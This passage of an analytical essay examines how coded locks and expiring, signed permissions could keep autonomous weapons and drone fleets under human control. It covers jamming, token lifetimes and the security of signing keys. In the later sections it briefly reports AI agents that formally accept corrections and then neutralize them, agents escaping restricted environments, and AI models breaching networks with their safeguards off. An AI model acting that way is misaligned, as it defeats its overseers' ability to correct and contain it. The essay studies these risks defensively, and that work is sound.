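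| May 2016, upgraded version | A 96 percent chance of completing a 72-hour mission without a failure | 13 of 20 missions had no essential failure |
| October 2018, upgraded version | An operator's station that completes 91 percent of missions without an essential failure | 59 percent |

The 2010 tampering result is especially relevant to coded locks because nuclear designers also built protection against tampering into their weapons. DOT&E blamed complicated software and safety features. Assuming a steady failure rate, the 2016 result means the operator's computer was failing about once a week, while the requirement allowed about one failure every ten weeks.

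The link to the operator also needed power. A platoon running a field of 20 control units for 60 hours might use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400. A tripwire mine needs no radio or laptop, so keeping a person in control accounted for much of this burden. DOT&E reported that by the 2018 test, leaders did not trust the system because it was unreliable and complex. It also found the system vulnerable to electronic warfare.

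In 2016, DOT&E reported that Spider's unclassified network also had no approved two-way connection to the Army's classified command network, so headquarters could not automatically see where the munitions were. A system in which headquarters sent permissions to weapons would have to solve the same problem.

### HIMARS launchers for Ukraine

The United States has reportedly also limited weapons it gave to another country. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had altered the HIMARS launchers they sent to Ukraine. These truck-mounted launchers can normally fire either rockets with a range of about 43 miles or a larger missile, ATACMS, which can reach 186 miles. The alteration prevented them from firing ATACMS, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

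American officials told the Journal that they wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. Some also worried that Ukraine might break its promise not to strike Russian territory with American weapons. The United States was not supplying ATACMS at the time, so the alteration mattered only if Ukraine obtained the missiles from one of the eight other countries that had them. Those countries would have needed American approval to transfer them legally. The alteration was therefore a backup in case one of them broke the export rules and Ukraine broke its promise.

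The Pentagon would not discuss how it had configured the launchers, so the evidence comes from unnamed officials. The method is not public, but the containers for the missiles and the rockets have the same outside dimensions, so a software change is more likely than a physical barrier.

The alteration had little effect on Ukraine's daily use of the launchers because they still fired the shorter-range rockets. It may not have lasted long, since Gustav Gressel, a military analyst, told the German broadcaster DW that the United States could reverse it. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023. The Kyiv Independent noted that an older launcher, the M270, can also fire these missiles, but the wording of OSW's *Ukraine attacks with ATACMS missiles. Day 603 of war* (2023) suggests that HIMARS launchers did so. If so, the United States had probably lifted the restriction. It still limited Ukraine's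 reach by supplying missiles with a range of only about 100 miles.

Ukraine got around a different American limit on its own. The United States delivered M777 howitzers without their GPS navigation and onboard computers, which Gressel linked to the fear that Russia might capture and study the equipment. The guns began to arrive in April 2022, and by May Ukrainian crews were reportedly using them with GIS Arta, Ukrainian software for coordinating artillery. Withholding a computer is a weaker limit than withholding a missile that only the supplier makes, because a buyer with good engineers can replace the computer much more easily.

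A supplier may be able to limit a weapon's use without a lock by withholding targeting data. In March 2025 the United States stopped sending Ukraine the data it used to aim HIMARS, according to UNN's *The USA has effectively disconnected HIMARS for Ukraine*, which relied on a journalist from The Economist. The launchers could still fire, but their crews had lost an important source of targeting information.

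### The alleged F-35 kill switch

That same month, a rumor spread in Europe that the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defense and the Swiss defense ministry also denied that Washington could control the aircraft remotely. There is no public evidence that such a switch exists.

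These denials did not end the argument, because F-35 users depend on the United States in other ways. They need American spare parts, software updates, and data files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars. An air force that lost this support could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working aircraft and older information about threats. Portugal's defense minister questioned whether his country should buy the F-35, given how unpredictable American policy had become. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, but it was also in a trade dispute with Washington, so fear of a switch was at most part of the reason.

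Buyers were reacting to what the United States might do with its influence, whether or not it had a switch. A buyer would also find it very hard to prove that software it could not fully inspect contained no hidden switch. Zittrain's advice to be open about such controls would address the suspicion of a secret switch, but it would not reassure a government that fears its supplier might use a disclosed one.

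### Ukraine's register of Starlink terminals

Ukraine has nevertheless asked the American company SpaceX to control the terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service on which Ukraine's own forces depend. Russian forces tried attaching Starlink terminals to drones in 2025 and were doing so in large numbers by January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). On January 27, drones reportedly carrying the terminals hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* explains that these drones fly low, resist jamming, and let an operator steer them in real time over long distances.

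The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine implementing Starlink registration to counter Russian use of US-produced terminals* reports that the Ukrainian government approved a "whitelist" of Starlink terminals on February 2 and that all others would lose service. Military units register their terminals in DELTA, one of the armed forces' digital systems, businesses apply online, and civilians take their terminals and identity documents to a government service center. The government decides which terminals are on the list, but only SpaceX can connect or disconnect them.

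Ukraine could instead have asked SpaceX to block terminals it knew were in Russian hands, but it would first have had to identify each one. A whitelist automatically blocks every unregistered terminal, including those of legitimate users who fail to register. The Record reported that more than 50,000 terminals were operating in Ukraine. If 2 percent had not been registered by the deadline, about 1,000 would have lost service, some of them perhaps at the front.

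SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on February 5, and Russian units' communications got worse, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said the change caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, most of whom had registered in time. He was responsible for the issue and had reason to call it a success, but OSW also reported that Russian forces had to change how they communicated for several days.

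The register identifies terminals but not their users, so if Russian soldiers capture a registered terminal, it should keep working until someone reports the loss and SpaceX disconnects it. A speed limit of about 75 kilometers an hour provides a second barrier, because Russian strike drones usually fly faster than that. The ministry said the limit would also apply to authorized terminals, which could prevent Ukraine from using Starlink to steer its own fast drones. But the ministry also promised verified users service "without restrictions", so the military may have exemptions.

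Both measures control the communications link, not the weapon. A drone that has lost its Starlink connection can still follow a course set before takeoff and explode at the end of it. If it can also find targets by itself, cutting the link may not stop the attack.

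## US rules and current proposals for machine-checked permission

A drone that finds its own targets after losing its communications link acts on whatever permission it had when it took off. The main US policy on such permission is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sets out for designers and commanders what an autonomous weapon must be able to do, but it does not require the weapon to check a code, key or digital signature before firing.

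### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's rules depend on how much the operator decides.

| Kind of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a "specific target group" such as one formation of tanks | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an engagement | No, if it defends bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by engaging objects and not people; otherwise yes |
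| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

In a senior review, three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

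The directive's central standard requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the standard does not require manual control or a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement. A commander can satisfy it by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

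The directive is more specific about limits, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If an enemy is jamming the link in that situation, the weapon can't receive the input and must end the engagement. A weapon that loses contact but stays within its limits can continue.

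It can be hard to tell whether a target is still the one the operator meant. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If they can drive at 30 kilometers an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometers. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

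The senior review approves a type of weapon, whereas a permissive action link code enables particular weapons at a particular time. Once the military has fielded an autonomous weapon, permission for each mission comes through ordinary orders and rules of engagement. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering. Engineers might well use signed commands to meet that requirement, but the directive does not specify a method. Protecting commands from forgery is also a narrower aim than keeping a weapon inert until a command arrives.

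Some weapons can do more than the rules allow. Just Security cites Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Other weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. This resembles the situation of Minuteman crews before 1977, whose equipment let them do what their orders forbade. Policy alone may be a weak safeguard. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

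### The overdue revision and a new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, required the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify signed permissions or any other method for doing this.

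In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision should also count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for any lock fitted to a drone, because the lock might confirm that a strike had permission when software elsewhere had selected the target.

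The 90 days ended on September 3, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The committees could still have received a new text that the public has not seen. Until a revision is published, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

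The Pentagon is reorganizing to field many more of these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a deadline of October 1, 2027, for the command to reach an initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

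The mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons quickly. It does not cover how those weapons would get permission to fire, which becomes harder to manage as their numbers grow. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each needs a decision every five minutes, the operator receives a request every 15 seconds on average and may end up approving everything. That risk is one reason to have machines check at least part of the permission.

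### Permission that shrinks quickly and returns slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, published one such proposal in August 2026 through the Modern War Institute at West Point. He starts from a weapon's "permission state," his term for the set of actions its software may take without new human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators, but the permission state is an engineering matter, and Oktenli is concerned that an enemy can manipulate it.

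His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or one clean position reading arrives. If the software restores permission as easily as it withdrew it, either event could let the weapon attack again. Permission might also switch rapidly on and off while conditions stay near a threshold.

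Engineers prevent this kind of switching with hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for turning something on and off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that the boiler does not restart every few seconds. Oktenli applies the idea to permission, proposing that a serious failure should remove it at once, while restoring it should require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

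Suppose the weapon's software checks its sensors once a second, and under jamming one check in ten looks clean by chance. If a single clean check restores permission, the weapon has a 99.8 percent chance of regaining it within a minute. If the rule requires five clean checks in a row, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The stricter rule also delays legitimate use. If 95 percent of checks come back clean once the jamming ends, the weapon takes about six seconds on average to regain permission.

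Those figures are invented, but they show why Oktenli does not want one recovery rule for every weapon. Six seconds hardly matters for a munition circling near civilians, but a missile at the speed of sound covers two kilometers in that time, so a system defending a base against it would need a faster rule. The calculation also assumes that clean readings come by chance. An enemy who controls the jammer can switch it off for five seconds, and then only independent confirmation or an operator would help.

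The restored permission should also remain tied to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data, the version of the AI model or the rules change before the weapon fires, the old authorization token should stop working. Permissive action links have no comparable feature. In the scattered-tanks case, the swarm's permission would lapse when it lost track of the formation.

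Oktenli wants lawyers and commanders to review these conditions before the military fields a weapon. Testers would then attack the weapon with jamming, decoys and pulsed interference while recording what it had permission to do at each moment. The Pentagon's testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded conditions, but it does not yet make the permission state a standard measurement. Oktenli describes the process in general terms, leaves the thresholds to each program, and reports no prototype or test results.

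### Would jamming create safe areas?

If an enemy knows that a weapon loses permission to attack when its sensors degrade, the enemy can jam the sensors continuously to keep an area safe from the weapon. The Pentagon once made a similar argument for letting Spider's tripwires fire the munition without an operator.

Oktenli answers that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full permission does nothing to defeat those attacks. In his words, this "converts uncertainty into permission", because the weapon may fire even though its sensors are still impaired.

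He also thinks a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. A munition that has lost permission to attack might still navigate, track a target, relay data or go to a safe area. Planners could let a munition keep attacking certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, and require outside confirmation for other kinds.

The jammer could be one of those targets. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and a jammer also has to transmit. Continuous jamming would then protect everything in the area except the jammer. An enemy could respond by jamming in short bursts from changing locations, which Oktenli accepts can be cheaper and harder to locate. His slow recovery rule would make those bursts more effective, because each one could suspend permission for longer than it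 lasted.

The reply reduces the problem without removing it. Some targets would be safe from some weapons while the jamming lasted, and a commander would have to attack them another way or wait. That seems acceptable for a munition hunting vehicles near a town, but much less so for a weapon defending a ship, where the crew may die if it does not fire. Oktenli's answer therefore depends on his refusal to set one rule for all weapons. But much then depends on the rule each program chooses, and officers under pressure to show results may choose loose ones.

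### Mission plans as legal documents that software can check

Oktenli's rule concerns whether the facts still support an attack, while the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is more concerned with who gave the weapon its authority and who answers for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI*, the November 2026 paper that describes AULA, deals mainly with AI agents in business and government, but its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons and groups of agents acting together.

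Existing computer protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to give it authority. A signed order to a weapon does not establish that responsibility or that right either.

AULA would close the gap with a registry that ties every AI system to at least one identifiable legal person. A cryptographic link would also tie the system to a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate while the system runs. For a military mission, the mission plan would be that document, and an "Accountable Officer" would connect the weapon to the chain of command. A clause in the document can incorporate the law in force at the time of each act. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" for extinguishing the system's authority.

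How well this would work for a weapon depends on what the plan contains. Software can easily check whether the weapon is inside an approved area or whether the time limit has passed. But deciding whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians takes judgment, which a cryptographic link does not improve. The link can only help show that the weapon is applying the plan its commander approved.

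The permission check would be harder to bypass if it ran on separate hardware between the targeting software and the firing circuit, like the buried switches in the first nuclear locks. If the check and the targeting software share a computer, an intruder who takes over that computer may be able to disable both. The paper cites a similar safeguard that already exists for ordinary software, an NVIDIA safety platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an AI agent that tries to leave its restricted environment.

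AULA includes two open protocols, LARC and AURA, but is still far from a working weapons control. The paper lists the protocol specification, a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions, and discusses defense use as one of the architecture's limits. Without a threat model, engineers cannot say which attackers the system should withstand. Sandia's engineers had the same difficulty when they tried to test protections for nuclear weapons.

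### A separate grant for each exact action

A commander can approve a plan without foreseeing the exact strike that software will later propose. Wu, Zhang and Wang, who work for a Chinese security company, address this problem for AI agents in general in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026). Their worked example is a bank transfer, but they list physical devices among the things an agent might control.

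The system keeps the approved intention separate from permission to act. If it were applied to a weapon, a commander might approve destroying rocket launchers in a certain valley before noon. The targeting software would then propose that a particular drone fire a particular missile at particular coordinates. The approved intention sets the bounds for that action, but the action still needs separate permission.

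The decision takes the form Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π). K is a root policy, such as a country's rules of engagement, and P is an operational policy, such as a brigade's orders. The brigade can add conditions but cannot weaken those in the root policy. The other inputs are the approved intention I, the exact action x, the evidence Ev, the circumstances Ctx and the time t. The function returns a decision d, a reason code r and a chain of reasoning π that another program can check.

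The system can allow an action only if every required piece of evidence is valid. It refuses if any evidence is missing, expired, unknown or contradictory. An approval produces a record of exactly what the system decided and why. This record does not itself permit the action, but a separate component can use it to issue a grant for that one action. The system checks the conditions again when someone tries to use the grant, and a successful use consumes it. The grant can also expire or be revoked before it is used.

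Wu and colleagues built a small version for financial transfers. It gave the specified result in all 34 fixed test cases and in 15 further checks on changed actions and the life of a grant. In each of 100 trials, they also sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. These results are encouraging but limited, because a system that failed in 3 percent of trials would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 in a row. Wu and colleagues say the results show that the specified rules can run, not that the system is ready for use.

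The single-use rule would be much harder to enforce on a battlefield. The test system kept its record of grants in one computer's memory, so it could check each request for a grant that had already been used. If two drones carry the same grant and lose contact with each other, neither can check whether the other has fired. Planners could avoid this by issuing each grant to one specific drone, which would keep its own record. But if that drone crashed, its unused grant would be lost, and another drone would need a new one over a link that might be jammed.

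The system also does not establish that the evidence is true or that the approved intention is what the commander wanted, and it can't guarantee that there is no other way to trigger the action. That guarantee would be critical in a weapon, because a maintenance connection that could fire the missile without a grant would bypass all the other checks.

### Who would hold the keys?

Oktenli does not name anyone who would hold the keys. Some versions of his recovery rule would let a weapon regain permission based on its own sensor readings, so the weapon would in effect issue the new token. A permissive action link, by contrast, requires a code from outside the weapon. Signing the token would show that nobody had altered it on its way between two parts of the weapon, but would give no protection if the part that issued it had relied on false readings.

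AULA traces authority to the registered legal person and, in the military, to the Accountable Officer. The registry would be independent, with a role for government, though the paper leaves open how to govern it. An independent registry could stop a commander from quietly changing which weapons had authority to act. It would also give an enemy another system to attack, and the armed forces might object to any outside body that could disable their weapons. Wu and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to issue grants correctly and protect the components that issue them.

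Under White House policy in Memorandum 11, no company may be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends, or block its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that held the only signing key would have that power, so the policy limits this arrangement. Company restrictions on military use were already in dispute when Trump signed the memorandum. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had retaliated, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

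Directive 3000.09 makes the combatant commanders, who run American military operations, responsible for using autonomous weapons within their approved limits. Their headquarters would be a natural place to keep the keys. The Autonomous Warfare Command might instead set a common token format so that one headquarters could authorize drones from every service, but nobody has publicly assigned either job.

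Oktenli does not mention the sixty years of nuclear practice that could inform such choices. Wu and colleagues build on research into computer access control. *Law at the Speed of AI* begins its argument with negligence law, company directors' duties and Robodebt, an Australian government scheme whose automated decisions harmed many people.

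## A drone mission under expiring permissions, worked through

In a hypothetical mission, an army sends a thousand autonomous drones to search a valley for rocket launchers for six hours. Each drone may attack only while it holds a valid authorization token, and each token lasts 30 minutes. The army loads the first token at launch, and headquarters sends 11 renewals by radio. A drone whose token has expired can still fly, watch and report. The mission's size is realistic. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

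Parts of such a system already exist. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype for the Portuguese Army in which a commander signs a credential for each link between a ground station and a drone. The credential specifies what the station may do and when the permission starts and ends. The credential controls who may direct the drone, not which targets the drone's own software may choose, but expiry and renewal would work in much the same way for both.

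### Eleven renewals

Suppose each renewal gets through 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a drone receives all 11 is 0.8 to the 11th power, or about 8.6 percent, so only about 86 of the thousand drones would have permission to attack for the whole six hours.

If a drone that misses one renewal can accept the next, about 800 drones have permission at any moment after the first half hour, and the average drone has it for 4.9 of the six hours. If one missed renewal ended permission for good, the average would fall to 2.3 hours. Any delay in restoring permission, such as the one in Oktenli's slow recovery rule, would increase the time drones spend without it.

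Ordinary radio faults would do much less harm. In laboratory tests with army radios, Rebolo and colleagues lost about 1.3 percent of the messages from the commander to the ground station. At that rate, 87 percent of the drones would keep unbroken permission. In a war, however, the enemy would try to block the link, and a jammer over the valley would stop the renewals to every drone there at once. The average might still be 80 percent, but the commander could have the whole force for most of the mission and then lose the use of it when the enemy chose to jam.

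### Why a commander would choose six hours

A single six-hour token removes the gaps. But if the enemy captures a drone after one hour, or someone sends it to the wrong place, it still has five hours of valid authority. With 30-minute tokens, it has at most half an hour. Shortening the token therefore limits the time for unwanted attacks but often blocks attacks the commander wants, which is the always/never problem.

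Headquarters could try to cancel a long token, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that cancellation is extremely hard, or even impossible, when the receiver checks a token entirely offline. The cancellation also has to travel over the same unreliable radio link. If headquarters discovers after an hour that all thousand drones have the wrong map, one cancellation message reaches about 800, and the other 200 keep their authority for five more hours. If the enemy jams the link, the message reaches none. With short tokens, headquarters only has to stop sending renewals, and jamming can't extend the old permission.

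The same feature is a weakness if the enemy destroys the headquarters. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that when credentials need regular renewal, authority lasts only a limited time after the controller is lost. In this mission the limit is half an hour, after which every drone stops attacking. General Lemnitzer had feared that locks on nuclear weapons in Europe would have the same result.

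Short tokens also help only if somebody notices that a drone has gone astray. A captured drone that stays in radio contact may keep receiving renewals. And if a drone passes its target to a second drone before its own token expires, the attack can still go ahead.

Counted in drone-hours, the long token looks better to the commander. With short tokens, the drones lack permission for 1,100 of the mission's 6,000 drone-hours. If the enemy captures ten drones after the first hour, six-hour tokens leave those drones authorized for a total of 50 more drone-hours, compared with at most five under short tokens. An hour of authority on a captured drone matters more than a typical hour of lost permission, because a misdirected drone might hit a hospital, while many of the gaps would do no harm. But the commander would see the gaps on every mission and might never see a captured drone turned against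 anyone.

In the Portuguese prototype, the commander also sets how long each credential lasts. A commander who has to work around the gaps can therefore remove them by setting a longer duration. By Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command likewise put readiness first when it kept the Minuteman enable code in the launch centers, whether or not that code was eight zeros.

Fatigue can have the same effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who are asked for approval too often start granting broad, standing permissions. The invented mission needs 11,000 renewals in six hours, or about one every two seconds. No officer could consider each one, so software would have to send them. The prototype's command terminal already works this way, issuing a new credential with the same terms when the old one is about to expire. A renewal then shows that the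 terminal is running and that nobody has stopped it, but not that anyone has recently decided the attack should continue.

Headquarters has options besides 30-minute and six-hour tokens. It could still send a renewal every 30 minutes but make each token last longer, so that a drone loses permission only after missing several renewals in a row.

| Token lasts | Renewals | Drones with unbroken permission | Authority left if captured after one hour |
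|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes | 9% | At most 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Every 30 minutes | 70% | At most 60 minutes |
| 90 minutes | Every 30 minutes | 94% | At most 90 minutes |
| 6 hours | None | 100% | 5 hours |

A 90-minute token is nearly as reliable for the commander as a six-hour one, and it leaves a captured drone authorized for less than a third as long. These figures depend on renewals failing independently, and two hours of continuous jamming would cause the 90-minute token to expire too. Even so, a commander can't justify a six-hour token just by showing that a half-hour one is unworkable, because there are better options in between.

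### Many attacks under one signature

A nuclear launch order contains a strike plan, so people have chosen the targets before the code unlocks any weapon, whereas a drone's token permits attacks that nobody has chosen yet. If each drone's software examines a possible target every five minutes and wrongly attacks one time in a thousand, up to about 70 of the thousand drones will attack something they should not have. All of these attacks could happen under valid tokens. Tokens that expire sooner would not help much, because headquarters would have no reason to stop renewing them until it learned of the mistakes.

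*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for military AI agents, lists several failures that it says have no equivalent in traditional automation. In one, an agent follows an order given in ordinary language but interprets it differently from the operator. Checking the order's signature can't detect this failure, because the software can misinterpret an order that nobody altered on the way.

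A reported Ukrainian test suggests how much a single permission might cover. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications link around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without a human making the final decision. The claim comes from a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Drones used this way could not receive renewals, so they would need a token valid for the whole flight.

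Some nuclear codes were also broad, such as the universal unlock code for land-based and submarine missiles. Unlike an ordinary coded lock, a token can at least set an area, a time limit and the permitted types of target.

Engineers could make the token narrower. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an authorization that specifies one agent, one action, the thing acted on and a period of validity. If an important detail changes, the agent needs a new decision. A drone's permission to attack a truck at one crossroads would then not cover a bus at the next. This would make the token much more like a nuclear code, but someone would have to approve each attack. If headquarters sent the approvals over the same radio link, about one in five would fail to arrive. If software aboard the drone gave them, software would again be choosing what to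 attack.

Even a broad token can end a mission that is going wrong, because it expires. *The Controllability Trap* also describes agents that formally accept a correction and then neutralize it as they change their plans. If separate hardware blocks the firing circuit unless it receives a fresh signature, the token's expiry stops further attacks whatever the agent has planned. A nuclear lock could not do this once it was open and out of reach. But expiry does little to ensure that the attacks before then are the right ones, and a commander with a thousand drones is likely to use broad tokens.

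### Ten million drones a year

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. In October the defense ministry announced that drone orders so far in 2026 were 5.5 times higher than a year earlier and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

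Nuclear procedures would not work at this scale. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. Airmen at Minot need about three weeks to change the launch codes for 150 missiles, or about seven a day. At that pace, they would need ten years to set the codes for one day's drones. Some of the drones cost less than $2,000, so an army could easily spend more on guarding a drone's keys than on the drone.

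Cheap drones are also hard to lock well. Rebolo and colleagues point out that MAVLink, a protocol many commercial drones use for commands, has no authentication or encryption. Their prototype deals with this by putting a separate program in front of the autopilot. Because the autopilot doesn't have to be modified, this protection is easy to add to a commercial drone, but someone who captures the drone might be able to disconnect the program and command the autopilot directly. Nuclear designers buried their switches inside the weapon to prevent this kind of bypass.

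Most of Ukraine's drones, however, would not need such a token. CSIS found that nobody had yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia had come closest, and that most drones fail if they lose the link to their operator. An army could begin with the much smaller number of drones that can choose targets on their own.

Digital keys don't need couriers either. A credential in the Portuguese prototype takes up at least 145 bytes, mostly keys and a signature. Over a tactical radio that carries about 5,000 bits a second, sending new credentials to a thousand drones every half hour would take about four minutes each time. For a hundred thousand drones, the army would need 13 such channels or one faster link. The computers should be fast enough, since those in the prototype processed a message in under three milliseconds on average.

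Headquarters could save even more time by broadcasting one renewal to all the drones, but captured drones would receive it too. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) offers a way to exclude them. All active drones share a group key. When the ground station learns that the enemy has captured one, it broadcasts a signed notice telling the others to reject that drone, and at the next key change it gives the new group key only to the others. The captured drone can't forge this notice because it lacks the station's signing key.

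This could work for very large fleets, as long as the army knows which drones to exclude. Nuclear forces account for every weapon, but an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month will often not know whether a missing drone blew up, crashed in a field or landed intact in front of the enemy. It would have to rely on expiry for losses it did not notice, which is another argument against the six-hour token.

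The number of drones does not rule out coded control, but it makes shared keys and automatic renewal very attractive. Both reduce a headquarters' control over any one drone.

### Nobody left to refuse

Officers in the command centers could question a nuclear order, and the launch crews could refuse to turn their keys. Vasily Arkhipov did refuse aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. A drone that accepts a valid signature has no crew to question or refuse the order.

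The loss is even greater when compared with today's drones. According to CSIS, Ukraine and Russia typically need three to six people to get one small piloted drone to its target, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A thousand such strikes at once, each with its own team, would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. If they were ordered to attack a column of refugees and only one person in a hundred objected, 30 to 60 people would object. In the invented mission, the only person who has to agree may be the one who controls the signing key.

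The same is true of a mutiny. Holifield feared a "Colonel's Revolt," but its leader would still have needed pilots willing to fly. A faction that got hold of a signing key and a thousand autonomous drones would have far fewer people to persuade.

But people's refusal to carry out an order was never a dependable safeguard. Launch crews are trained to treat a matching code as a genuine order, and British submarine captains do not know their targets. Gower condemned Robert Forsyth's private agreement with his captain about when to fire. A soldier may also obey an unlawful order out of fear, while software that blocks attacks outside a permitted area does so every time.

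Armies could also put people back into the process at other points. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. They would prevent an AI model's output from directly triggering an attack, let authorized people reject that output, and send unclear or very serious cases to a higher level for review. Requiring two officers to sign each token would be a similar safeguard.

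These measures would help, but they would not fully replace the crews. Fewer people would review the decisions, and they might all work for the same commander. Software can refuse only in situations that somebody foresaw when writing its rules, and whoever controls the rules can change them. Wei and Shu want the state to control an AI system's "refusal logic" so that a private supplier cannot limit military operations. That would protect the armed forces from a company that changes its terms during a war. It would also remove a possible objector and let the government rewrite rules that might block its own orders.

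The nuclear comparison is weakest here. On a Minuteman missile, the enable code prepared the weapon, but the crew still had to turn the switches to launch it. If a drone's software can attack as soon as it has a valid token, the lock must replace part of the crew's role as well as control whether the weapon is enabled.

### The computer that signs

A key that signs a renewal every 30 minutes has to be on a computer in regular contact with the force, whereas a nuclear unlock code can stay in a safe for years. In the Portuguese prototype, the authority that certifies each machine's identity is offline and physically isolated, but the commander's terminal signs and sends credentials throughout the mission. Rebolo and colleagues assume that no enemy can capture the terminal and acknowledge that the whole system depends on it. An intruder who took it over could sign new permissions, or stop the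 renewals and disarm the thousand drones within half an hour.

Such attacks are becoming easier. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That is longer than the invented mission, but an attacker could start on the signing network before the drones took off. A well-guarded military network should be harder to break into, because the simulated one had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra initial access.

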